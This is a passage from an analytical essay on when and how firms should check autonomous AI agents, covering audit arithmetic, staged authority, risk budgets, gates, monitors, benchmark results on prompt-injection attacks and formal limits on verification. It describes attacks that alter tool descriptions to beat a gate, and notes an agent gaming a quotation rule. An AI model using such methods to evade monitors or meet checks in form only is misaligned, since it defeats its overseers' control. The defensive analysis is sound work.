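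All of these figures are estimates, and *d* is easy to overestimate because a checker may share the agent's blind spots. The cost of checking also varies greatly with the type of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this cost limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. When software copies fields from a document, checking takes far less work than copying, so the tool can pay for itself even if a person reviews everything. When the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding, and the tool saves little. Suppose one in ten of the agent's supplier recommendations is bad, and a buyer catches half of the bad ones by spending two days, at a cost of €800, on each recommendation. Even ignoring false holds, that check is worth doing only if a bad supplier would cost more than €16,000.

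The firm can also estimate *p* for each decision instead of using one average. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026), Zhang, Seedat and colleagues did this for an agent that diagnosed patients from hospital records. A language model scored each step of the diagnosis against clinical guidelines, and a statistical model turned the scores into a probability that the diagnosis was right. If that probability was uncertain, the system consulted more guidelines and compared rival diagnoses. Given one right and one wrong diagnosis, it rated the right one higher about 94% of the time. The method needs written guidelines and past cases with known answers, and a firm has many of these for matching invoices but few for choosing suppliers.

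### Act, check or decline

Sometimes an agent's best choice is to do nothing, rather than act or check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that has remembered a shipping address for sixty days. It can send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and if it can't get confirmation, it shouldn't send the item. The address is equally likely to be right in each case, so the agent can't decide what to do from a score for the memory alone.

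To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose the address has a 1% chance of being wrong, a check costs €6 and is right nine times in ten, and calling off the shipment costs €20. The agent should send the parcel without checking if misdirecting it would lose less than about €907, check first if the loss would be between that and €11,840, and decline without checking if the loss would be larger. An address that passed the check would still have about a 1 in 890 chance of being wrong, which is too risky when the potential loss is large enough. A perfect check at the same price would be worth buying however large the loss.

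Wang and colleagues also point out that a check is useless if no result could change what the agent does. They built a gate on these principles and tested it on simulated tasks in which some memories were out of date and some checks were unreliable. The gate used 34% fewer resources on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. Running every available check used more resources and still allowed some harmful actions. However, the gate allowed only 44% of the proposed actions.

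*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI reviewer follows this kind of arithmetic. The experimenters told Claude Sonnet 5.5 how often drafts contained an error, that each lookup took three minutes, and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Across 540 sessions, the model nearly always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where the expected time was almost the same either way, it checked every line in 54% of sessions.

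### Random audits

If the firm checks every invoice above the €777 limit and none below it, a fraudster who discovers the limit can send 50 invoices for €700 without any being checked. The firm also won't find out if the agent gets worse at small invoices, because it has stopped collecting evidence about them.

Suppose the firm also checks 5% of its smaller invoices, chosen at random so that neither the agent nor any supplier can predict which ones. If the check catches nine in ten bad invoices, each bad invoice now has a 4.5% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that all 50 get through is 0.955⁵⁰, or about 10%. Checking at this rate deters fraud better than it prevents loss. A fraudster who kept going would collect on an average of about 21 invoices before the first alarm, nearly €15,000 in total.

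For 10,000 small invoices a year, the audit costs about €3,500. No single check is worth its price, but together they give the firm an estimate of *p* for small invoices, which it needs to know whether €777 is still the right limit. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of where an agent should ask its user for confirmation, similarly argues that as agents improve, occasional checks catch fewer errors but help keep users from becoming complacent.

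### Widening authority in steps

A new employee usually starts with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after doing it well. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same progression for agents. The agent may ask for more authority, and its results count as evidence, but it can't decide whether the evidence is good enough or raise the limit its principal has set.

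*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) divides the progression toward autonomy into four levels. In "shadow", the agent only drafts actions. In "assist", a person approves each draft. At the third level, the agent acts and a person spot-checks its work, and at the fourth, it acts freely, with an audit afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so a purchasing agent could match invoices autonomously while only drafting supplier contracts. Legal commitments and large refunds always require approval, whatever the agent's record elsewhere.

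Most of these designs make authority harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent is promoted only if there is evidence that it is competent at the particular skill and a person has recorded their approval, but it is demoted automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) applies this to coding agents, which lose a level if, for example, a model upgrade worsens their results on a fixed set of tests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and make permissions for work in areas such as healthcare depend on the current risk.

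Clinton describes a similar practice at Anthropic, where the company enables an agent for a small group, watches the logs, and then expands access. Before enabling an agent, the security team asks what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone would notice. An agent that reads nothing an outsider could have written gets quick approval. The answers roughly match the rule's terms. Untrusted content raises *p*, the agent's powers determine *L*, and good logs help people catch a bad decision before the loss grows.

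The worst outcome the team could construct for the incident-response agent described earlier was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in an already restricted channel, and it accepted that risk. Clinton argues that security chiefs who refuse requests for such agents push employees into connecting them without telling anyone, which leaves the firm with no logs and no off switch. He writes that "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever." Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the problem he describes is real and belongs in any estimate of *h*.

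### A risk budget for each task

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. For example, a planted log entry might make it restart a service repeatedly. Each restart may be within the agent's permissions, but together they keep the service offline. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the total risk an agent can accumulate over a task. They trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

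Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as the permitted recipient of an email or a maximum of $200 per transfer. It also assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of the tools that similar tasks have used, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. RATION sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 will exceed it.

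During the task, ordinary code compares every proposed call with the policy. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. When a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. A false hold does very little harm, so a low threshold makes sense.

Attacks on RATION almost never succeeded on AgentDojo, the benchmark most of the access-control designs used. The agent completed 77% of tasks under attack with RATION, compared with 58% undefended and 43% with CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from. DTap, a newer benchmark with 14 simulated domains, was harder. RATION cut the attack success rate there from 38.7% to 16.5% and raised task completion under attack from 65.7% to 69.1%. Restricting the agent to tools chosen in advance stopped more attacks, but the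 agent completed only 27% of tasks.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the explicit limits reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool list lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. Much of RATION's protection therefore comes from fixed rules of the kind that supporters of default distrust already recommend, and a smaller part comes from comparing the agent with its past behaviour.

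RATION also measures activity rather than money, so unless the user states a limit, a €50,000 transfer uses no more of the budget than a €50 one. Du and colleagues suggest firms add measures suited to their own work. For a purchasing agent, an obvious measure is the total paid to new accounts.

### How much a clean record proves

A firm that widens an agent's authority needs to know how much evidence is enough. Suppose the agent has made *n* payments, all of them correct. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of making no errors would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

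The table puts this bound into the rule as *p*, with the German firm's other figures unchanged.

| Clean payments | Upper bound on failure rate | Checking pays for losses above |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | €777 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about €7,800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about €78,000 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | about €7.8 million |

The number of clean payments the firm needs to see before it stops checking therefore grows in proportion to the possible loss. At 1,000 invoices a month, the firm would need 250 years to reach three million clean payments.

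Even then the bound would be above zero, as Lonkar (2026) stresses in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier may not be. An agent that can read one supplier's layout will probably read the next hundred invoices from that supplier correctly, so those hundred are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent trials. Lonkar would also set separate limits for critical fields. Software that reads 99.9% of characters correctly may still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and reading the address lines accurately doesn't make up for that error.

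In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same model of failure to argue that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They took a typical requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A dependable estimate would also need far more than one failure.

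Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried that with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, they calculated that the failure rate would be low enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected running several separately written programs and taking a vote, because nobody could show that the programs would fail independently.

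Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system handles one input a day but engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing could show in 1.3 years that it meets the same standard. A purchasing agent is closer to this than to a flight computer, since a firm can run it on last year's invoices overnight. But somebody has to know the right answer for each invoice, and last year's supply is limited. Paying invoices also requires far less reliability than flying an aircraft. Their argument rules out relying on a track record alone where a single failure would be catastrophic, but a record is still quite usable for payments of a few thousand euros.

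### Two systems judged by their results

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers instead of having someone check each turn of the wheel in advance. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with no human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

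The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. It also pools many versions of the software, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

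The company chose these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently analysed 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The reduction in all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. The institute adds that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion, partly because other companies don't disclose their mileage.

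A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, published in The Lancet in January 2026, comes even closer to proportionate checking because the AI's risk score determined how much human checking each mammogram received. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, one radiologist read mammograms that the software scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

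The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was almost the same. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

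The extra detections warrant some caution. According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 additional cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years without AI. Some of those women benefited from early treatment, and others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

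Both systems were well suited to this kind of verification because crashes and cancers usually become known, the same sort of decision recurs many thousands of times, and people doing the same job provide a comparison. A firm could similarly compare its agent's payment errors with those of its clerks. It couldn't do this for the choice of a pump supplier, which comes up only every few years. The Swedish trial also never left a mammogram to the software alone.

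### What the distrustful reply

Supporters of default distrust object that a track record covers only the past, and an attacker can do something new. Thirty thousand clean payments in a year without attacks are almost no evidence of how an agent will handle its first forged invoice. When Du and colleagues let attackers optimise against RATION in DTap's telecom domain, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the design had assumed were trustworthy. Restoring the genuine descriptions before each run brought the rate down to 1.2%.

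Changing the rule's estimates can answer part of this objection. Wherever outsiders can put text in front of the agent, the firm should estimate *p* from deliberate attacks rather than the agent's ordinary record, and set *L* to the most the agent could pay. Those estimates go out of date as attackers learn, so it is safer to limit the loss directly, for instance by restricting the bank tool to accounts on file. The rule supports this too, because *c* is close to zero when ordinary code does the checking. If the code seldom stops a good payment, checking is worthwhile for almost every invoice. The two camps therefore have little to disagree about when *c* is this low.

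Conditions can also change without any attacker. Waymo's cities get very little snow, so its record is weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a blizzard. An agent that has handled German invoices perfectly may misread the dates on American ones. A firm can therefore count only decisions of the same kind towards the record, and start again from full checking when something new appears. The firm may not notice that something is new, but random audits help.

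A model update changes the agent itself, and can make it better overall but worse for particular patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of one commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But 11 of those 737 cancers lost the highest score, as did 24 of the 200 interval cancers. Under the Swedish arrangement, each of those mammograms would have gone from two readers to one.

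Automatic demotion after an update handles most of this, and replaying old invoices can rebuild part of the record quickly. A replay won't reveal abilities that the old tasks never required, such as the one the incident-response agent showed when it suddenly asked a second agent for help. Clinton advises setting limits on access and actions without relying on what the present model seems unable to do.

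The rule works worst for losses that would bankrupt the firm, because it relies on an average over many payments and a bankrupt firm can't make any more. Suppose a single bad payment of €5 million would bankrupt the firm, and the chance of one really is one in a million. The expected saving from a check is then €4.50, which is less than its €7 cost. Under the rule the firm should skip the check, but almost any owner would pay for it.

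The firm would still check if it used an upper bound on the rate of bad payments. After 30,000 clean payments, that bound is one in 10,000, which makes the check worth €450. The greater danger is that the firm treats passing the check as permission to pay, even though the check misses one bad payment in ten. It does better to cap what the agent can pay at a sum the firm could survive losing, however good the agent's record becomes. Assigning bankruptcy a figure higher than its cost in money would make the answer depend on a made-up number.

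## What can be checked in an open-ended decision, and how to bound the check

Code can easily enforce a cap on payments by comparing two numbers, but nobody can check in the same way whether the firm chose a good supplier. Much of the disagreement over default distrust is about how much of an open-ended decision can be checked like the cap. Some people overestimate the scope of a sound theorem from 1951 when they take it to show that nobody can verify what agents do.

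### What Rice's theorem rules out

In his doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice considered properties of what programs do, such as never paying a stranger. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

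The proof shows that any such checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can do. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever pays a stranger. For any program Q, one could write a second program that simulates Q without letting it pay anyone, and then pays a stranger if and only if Q finishes. Running the checker on the second program would therefore reveal whether Q finishes.

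Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Anyone who saw the program open the safe would know at once that it was harmful, but watching it run for a million steps without incident wouldn't prove it harmless. Pérez-Acle proves that, for prohibitions in general, watching eventually catches every violation, but no checking procedure can clear every safe program.

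A firm can keep an agent within its refund limit without predicting what the agent will do. Code adds each proposed refund to the day's total and refuses any that would take it over the limit. Some recent papers draw sweeping conclusions from results like those above. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify a general AI system's safe behaviour over all possible inputs. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. That is correct if the task is to read an arbitrary program and predict whether it will ever exceed the limit, but the firm's code only has to check each refund before it is issued.

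Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove more generally, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, that a monitor able to see and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions without blocking anything the ban permits. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, because the agent submits each action and waits for a decision. This answers the objection in *The Two Boundaries* (2026) that no monitor can determine, for every program, whether its next action will violate a policy.

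Restricting the programs also helps. Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel only if a verifier can prove them safe, so the verifier rejects some harmless ones. The Ethereum blockchain charges for every step of computation, so no program on it can run forever. Pérez-Acle shows that with a time limit, any rule about a program's behaviour within that limit can be checked. But a checker that is never wrong has to run some programs for almost the whole limit.

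Rice's theorem also does not specify how often a checker will be wrong. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that monitored eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while one that monitored 128 steps missed none. But programs written to defeat a particular test beat every test that used a shortcut.

The theorem matters in practice again when the agent's action is to hand over a program. If the purchasing agent writes a script that reorders stock automatically, no general method can decide from the script alone whether it will ever overspend. The firm can still require the script's orders to pass through the same gate as the agent's. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accurately describes these limits as counting against a general procedure for certifying open-ended systems,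 while allowing that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

### Never and eventually

A gate can enforce a refund limit because exceeding the limit is a definite event that it can stop. Many of the things a firm wants from a purchasing agent, such as getting the housings delivered, are outcomes, and a gate has no event to stop while an outcome has yet to happen.

Computer scientists call these two kinds of requirement *safety* and *liveness*, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in the 1970s. Informally, a safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define both formally. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

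- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation could put things right. "Never pay the same invoice twice" is one, because a second payment breaks it for good.
- A property is a liveness property if every unfinished run, whatever has happened so far, could still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" is one, because an invoice that has waited three years could still be paid tomorrow.

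"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A rule against ordering blue folders is a safety property, while "the patient eventually gets the medicine" is a liveness property, even though it matters far more to the patient.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, as they define the term, combines a safety property (something bad never happens) and a liveness property (something good eventually happens). For example, "Pay every genuine invoice exactly once" combines never paying an invoice twice with eventually paying each genuine one. A firm can split its own requirements this way, which is useful because the two parts need different treatment.

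### What a gate can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system controls work like this. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Its decision can depend only on what has happened so far, so it has to reject a bad run at some definite point. A liveness property has no such point, since any run could still satisfy it later.

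His example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. Similarly, a gate can block a forbidden payment but can't make a good purchase happen.

A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because once someone has waited longer, nothing can undo the violation. But halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can only record the failure. A four-week delivery deadline works the same way. It is useful because it replaces "the housings eventually arrive" with a requirement the firm can check on a particular day, but if the check fails, the housings are already late.

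Schneider found that rules about information flow are harder still, because they can't be judged from a single run. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Similarly, to know whether a supplier's hidden text influenced the agent's choice, the firm needs to know what the agent would have chosen without it, and no record of the actual run contains that.

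Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. A gate can cap the total sent to each recipient in a day, because it needs only a running total and a trusted clock. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the payment is made before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. Firms often rewrite such rules so that a gate can enforce them. "Never pay before the warehouse confirms delivery" is a safety property, and it gives the supplier a reason to deliver. Ray also separates rules that code can evaluate from those that depend on meaning. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is only as reliable as whatever decides what counts as personal data.

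*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of gates. It tested an airline customer-service agent on a benchmark in which the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. Adding four gates in ordinary code, such as one that checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same improvement. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single set of runs.

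In tasks where at least one gate intervened, GPT-4o mini still succeeded only 33% of the time. The gates stopped the forbidden change, but the agent often failed to find the right one. The gates also varied greatly in accuracy. One was right all 161 times it refused a request, while another was right in only 5% of its refusals. The system was designed to let a request through if the gate itself crashed. A firm that distrusts its agent by default would have to block the request instead, and accept that a bug in a gate could halt work.

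Gates of this kind take little compute to run. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to turn a written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work, and the resulting gate takes about three microseconds per decision. A second language model that judged each decision did about as well on completed tasks, but needed 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations. In one set of 288 attacks on *NOMOS*, the agent tried to carry out the attacker's request 122 times, and the gate refused every attempt.

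### When nobody knows the right answer

Software testers ran into the harder problem decades ago. They test a program by comparing its output with the right answer, and they call the source of that answer an *oracle*. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) points out that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, and other programs produce more output than anyone could check.

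When an agent chooses a supplier, there is no known correct answer to check the choice against. Even later, the firm can't fully determine whether the choice was right, because it sees only how the chosen supplier performs.

Weyuker noticed that a tester can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a payroll program reports a total smaller than the largest salary, the tester can reject it without adding up the payroll. Most checks on open-ended decisions depend on this. They can detect signs that a decision is bad and limit the harm it can do, but they don't show that it is good.

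### Limits, invariants and consistency

The simplest method is least agency, which limits the agent's options. A list of approved suppliers keeps out most fraudsters, but it also excludes excellent suppliers that nobody has approved yet. Budgets and deadlines limit how much money or time a bad decision can use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting how fast agents use resources, partly to interrupt tasks that run too long.

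An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true after every action. A firm might require that total commitments never exceed the budget, or that every order match a request from the factory. Invariants can also protect things the agent overlooked. The agent that dropped the factory's emergency supplier to cut costs broke no spending rule, but an invariant requiring two active suppliers for every critical part would have stopped it. But somebody has to think of the invariant beforehand.

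Another method compares the agent's answers with one another. Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. The firm doesn't know which supplier is best, but it does know how the answer should behave when the question changes:

- Shuffling the order of the quotations shouldn't change the choice.
- Replacing the suppliers' names with numbers shouldn't change it either, if reputation isn't supposed to count.
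- If the chosen supplier cuts its price and nothing else changes, the agent should still choose it.
- Removing a covering letter that contains no facts about the housings should make no difference.

If one of these tests fails, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though nobody knows which. The last test also gives some evidence about whether hidden text influenced the choice, which no record of a single run could provide. A firm can rerun an agent as often as it likes, whereas a human buyer would remember the first attempt. Language models vary somewhat from run to run, so the firm should run each version a few times before giving much weight to a difference.

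Passing proves much less than failing. An agent that always chose the supplier with the most employees would pass all four tests.

### Choosing the pump supplier

Suppose the firm will pay at most $50 per pump housing, buys only from approved suppliers, and requires three quotations before any order. The purchasing agent has obtained three.

| Supplier | Price each | Delivery | Defects in past orders |
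|---|---|---|---|
| X | $41 | 7 weeks | 2% |
| Y | $46 | 4 weeks | 1% |
| Z | $49 | 5 weeks | 1.5% |

All three suppliers are on the approved list, and their quotations are on file and under the price cap, so an order to any of them would pass the firm's rules. The results of these checks are hard to dispute, and the checks catch serious failures, such as an order to a company that doesn't exist.

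Code can also make simple comparisons between options. Z costs more than Y, is slower, and has more defects, so if the agent picks Z, something is probably wrong. The gate can hold the order and require an explanation. It shouldn't refuse the order outright, because there may be a good reason that isn't in the table, such as news that Y is about to lose its foundry.

No check of this kind can choose between X and Y. X is $5 cheaper but three weeks slower, so leaving defects aside, Y is better if each week of delay costs the factory more than about $1.67 per housing. If the production manager sets that cost at $2, code can confirm that Y is better. This confirms that the agent applied the manager's figure correctly, but not that the figure reflects what the factory needs.

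The firm's requirements therefore differ in when anyone can check them, and in what a pass leaves open.

| Requirement | When the firm can check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is approved | Before ordering | Whether it still deserves approval |
| The price is at most $50 | Before ordering | Whether $46 is a good price |
| Three quotations exist | Before ordering | Whether the three really compete |
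| No other quotation is better on every recorded point | Before ordering | Anything nobody recorded |
| The housings arrive within four weeks | After four weeks | Whether the next batch will |
| The housings last ten years | After ten years | Very little, but far too late |
| This is the best supplier | Never | |

The third row is weaker than it looks. Code can count quotations, but two of them may come from companies with the same owner, or the agent may have asked two suppliers that it knew would be too expensive. An agent under pressure to satisfy the rule can do so without serving its purpose. Pérez-Acle still recommends writing requirements in this form, so that an observable action by the program is enough to show compliance. By that standard, "obtain three quotations before ordering" is a better requirement than "never overlook a good supplier".

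Supporters of default distrust can fairly say that the firm can check four of the seven requirements before it spends anything. Critics can reply that the firm employs a buyer mainly to meet the other three.

### Declining, and a simple controller that takes over

When no check can settle a decision, the agent can decline to make it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to set agents up to stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. This works if doing nothing is safe, as it is for most invoices, at least for a few days. But declining only delays the decision, and a factory that keeps putting off its choice of supplier will eventually run out of housings.

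In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, a method for controlling systems that can't just stop, such as aircraft. The system normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A simple controller, which engineers have verified thoroughly, serves as a backup. A small program monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it couldn't recover from. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, where a controller based on the older 747's control laws backed up the new flight software.

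The important step is deciding when ordinary code takes over from the agent. Suppose the factory uses 20 housings a week and its present supplier, which is reliable but expensive, delivers in four weeks. The factory needs at least 80 housings in stock when it orders from that supplier, or 100 with a week's margin. While the stock is above 100, the agent can search, negotiate and wait for quotations. When the stock falls to 100, a few lines of code order another 200 from the present supplier at the usual price.

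Unlike a monitor that can only halt a program, the simple controller can make an acceptable purchase itself. This works however badly the agent chooses, provided that the code counts only housings in the warehouse and ignores those that someone has promised. The guarantee depends on the present supplier continuing to deliver on time, the factory not suddenly needing more housings, and the agent having no power to close that supplier's account.

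The drawback is that the fallback sometimes takes over when the agent was about to find something better. Ray describes a related method, a shield, which checks each action of a learned controller before it takes effect. Ray notes that shields assume a condition that code can check and a simplified model of the world. Stock levels meet those assumptions well, but a decision about where to build the next factory doesn't, because no simple controller could make an acceptable choice instead.

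### Fifty steps at 99%

An agent may take dozens of steps to choose a supplier, such as reading quotations, converting currencies, looking up delivery records and comparing drawings. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives 36.6% for 100 steps.

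If a check after each step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance that all 50 steps succeed is then 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

A single check at the end works less well than checks along the way. Suppose it also catches nine bad results in ten, and the agent starts again whenever it catches one. About 94% of the results that eventually pass will be right, which is nearly as good, but the agent will take 78 steps on average instead of about 50. It also can't start again if it has done something irreversible, such as sending the factory's drawings to a supplier at step 12. And a final check will probably catch fewer than nine in ten, because an error like a wrong currency conversion is obvious beside the original quotation but hard to spot in a finished recommendation.

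Liang calculates that an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps needs a check every 22 steps to keep at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is correct. An agent that succeeds at 99.9% needs one every 223 steps. More reliable agents need fewer checks, but for any given agent the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task.

These figures come from a simple model that assumes errors are independent, and real errors aren't. An agent that misunderstands at step 2 what the factory wants may repeat the mistake in 30 later steps. When errors cluster like this, more than 60% of runs will be free of them, but the runs that have errors will have more of them. A check on each step may also miss the whole cluster, because every step follows correctly from the misunderstanding.

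Most steps towards an open-ended decision are narrow and have right answers, so the checks should probably focus on these. Code can check the currency conversion against the bank's rate and the delivery record against the database. The final judgement between X and Y stays unchecked, but the agent makes it using correct figures.

### What can't be undone

If a firm can't tell whether a decision is good, it can try to make the decision easy to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact, their likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. For the pump housings, the firm might order ten samples from Y, then 100, and only then sign a contract. At each stage, the firm can stop at little cost, and it learns something it couldn't learn from a quotation.

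The early stages provide limited evidence of quality. If all ten samples are sound, the true defect rate could still be as high as 26%, using the same 95% bound as for clean payments. After 100 sound housings, the bound is about 3%. Y may also have sent its best samples.

Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. A right to cancel within 30 days helps little if the housings start to leak after their first winter. Some effects can't be reversed even if someone notices them immediately.

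Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. Once the agent has sent confidential drawings to three suppliers, they know what the drawings contain, even if the agent cancels the enquiry. A check on disclosure therefore has to happen before the message goes out, though the agent may need to send some of the drawings to get a quotation.

Harm to other people is often just as permanent. If Y is a small company, it may hire two machinists and turn away another customer because of the firm's order. Cancelling the order puts the firm back where it started, but not Y or the machinists. A firm that counts only its own losses will classify the order as reversible.

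Small effects can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose the agent sends each order to whichever supplier is slightly cheaper that week. No single order has a lasting effect, but after two years one supplier has had so little work that it closes its casting line, and the factory loses its alternative. A rule that each supplier gets at least a quarter of the orders would prevent this, but like other invariants, it protects only against harms that somebody foresaw.

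A firm could measure how much of the loss from open-ended decisions these limits would prevent, which is the practical point in dispute. For a few hundred parts, it could split each order between the supplier the agent chose and one an experienced buyer chose, compare how both performed, and work out how much of the loss came from orders that broke a checkable rule. If most of it did, default distrust would protect the firm well, even for decisions that nobody can fully verify. If most came from orders that passed every check, gates and fallbacks would still limit the damage, but the firm would need someone or something able to judge the choice itself.

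## Whether an automated checker is more reliable than the agent

Code can't determine whether the factory should buy its pump housings from X or Y, and a proof kernel can't either, because the choice isn't a formal statement it can check. The cheapest checker available is another language model, which reads the agent's recommendation and passes or holds it. That model makes mistakes too, so the firm needs to know how often the recommendations it passes are right.

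### The value of a pass

Suppose 5% of the agent's decisions are bad, and the checker passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it passes about 902 of the 950 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. About 1.1% of the passed decisions are therefore bad.

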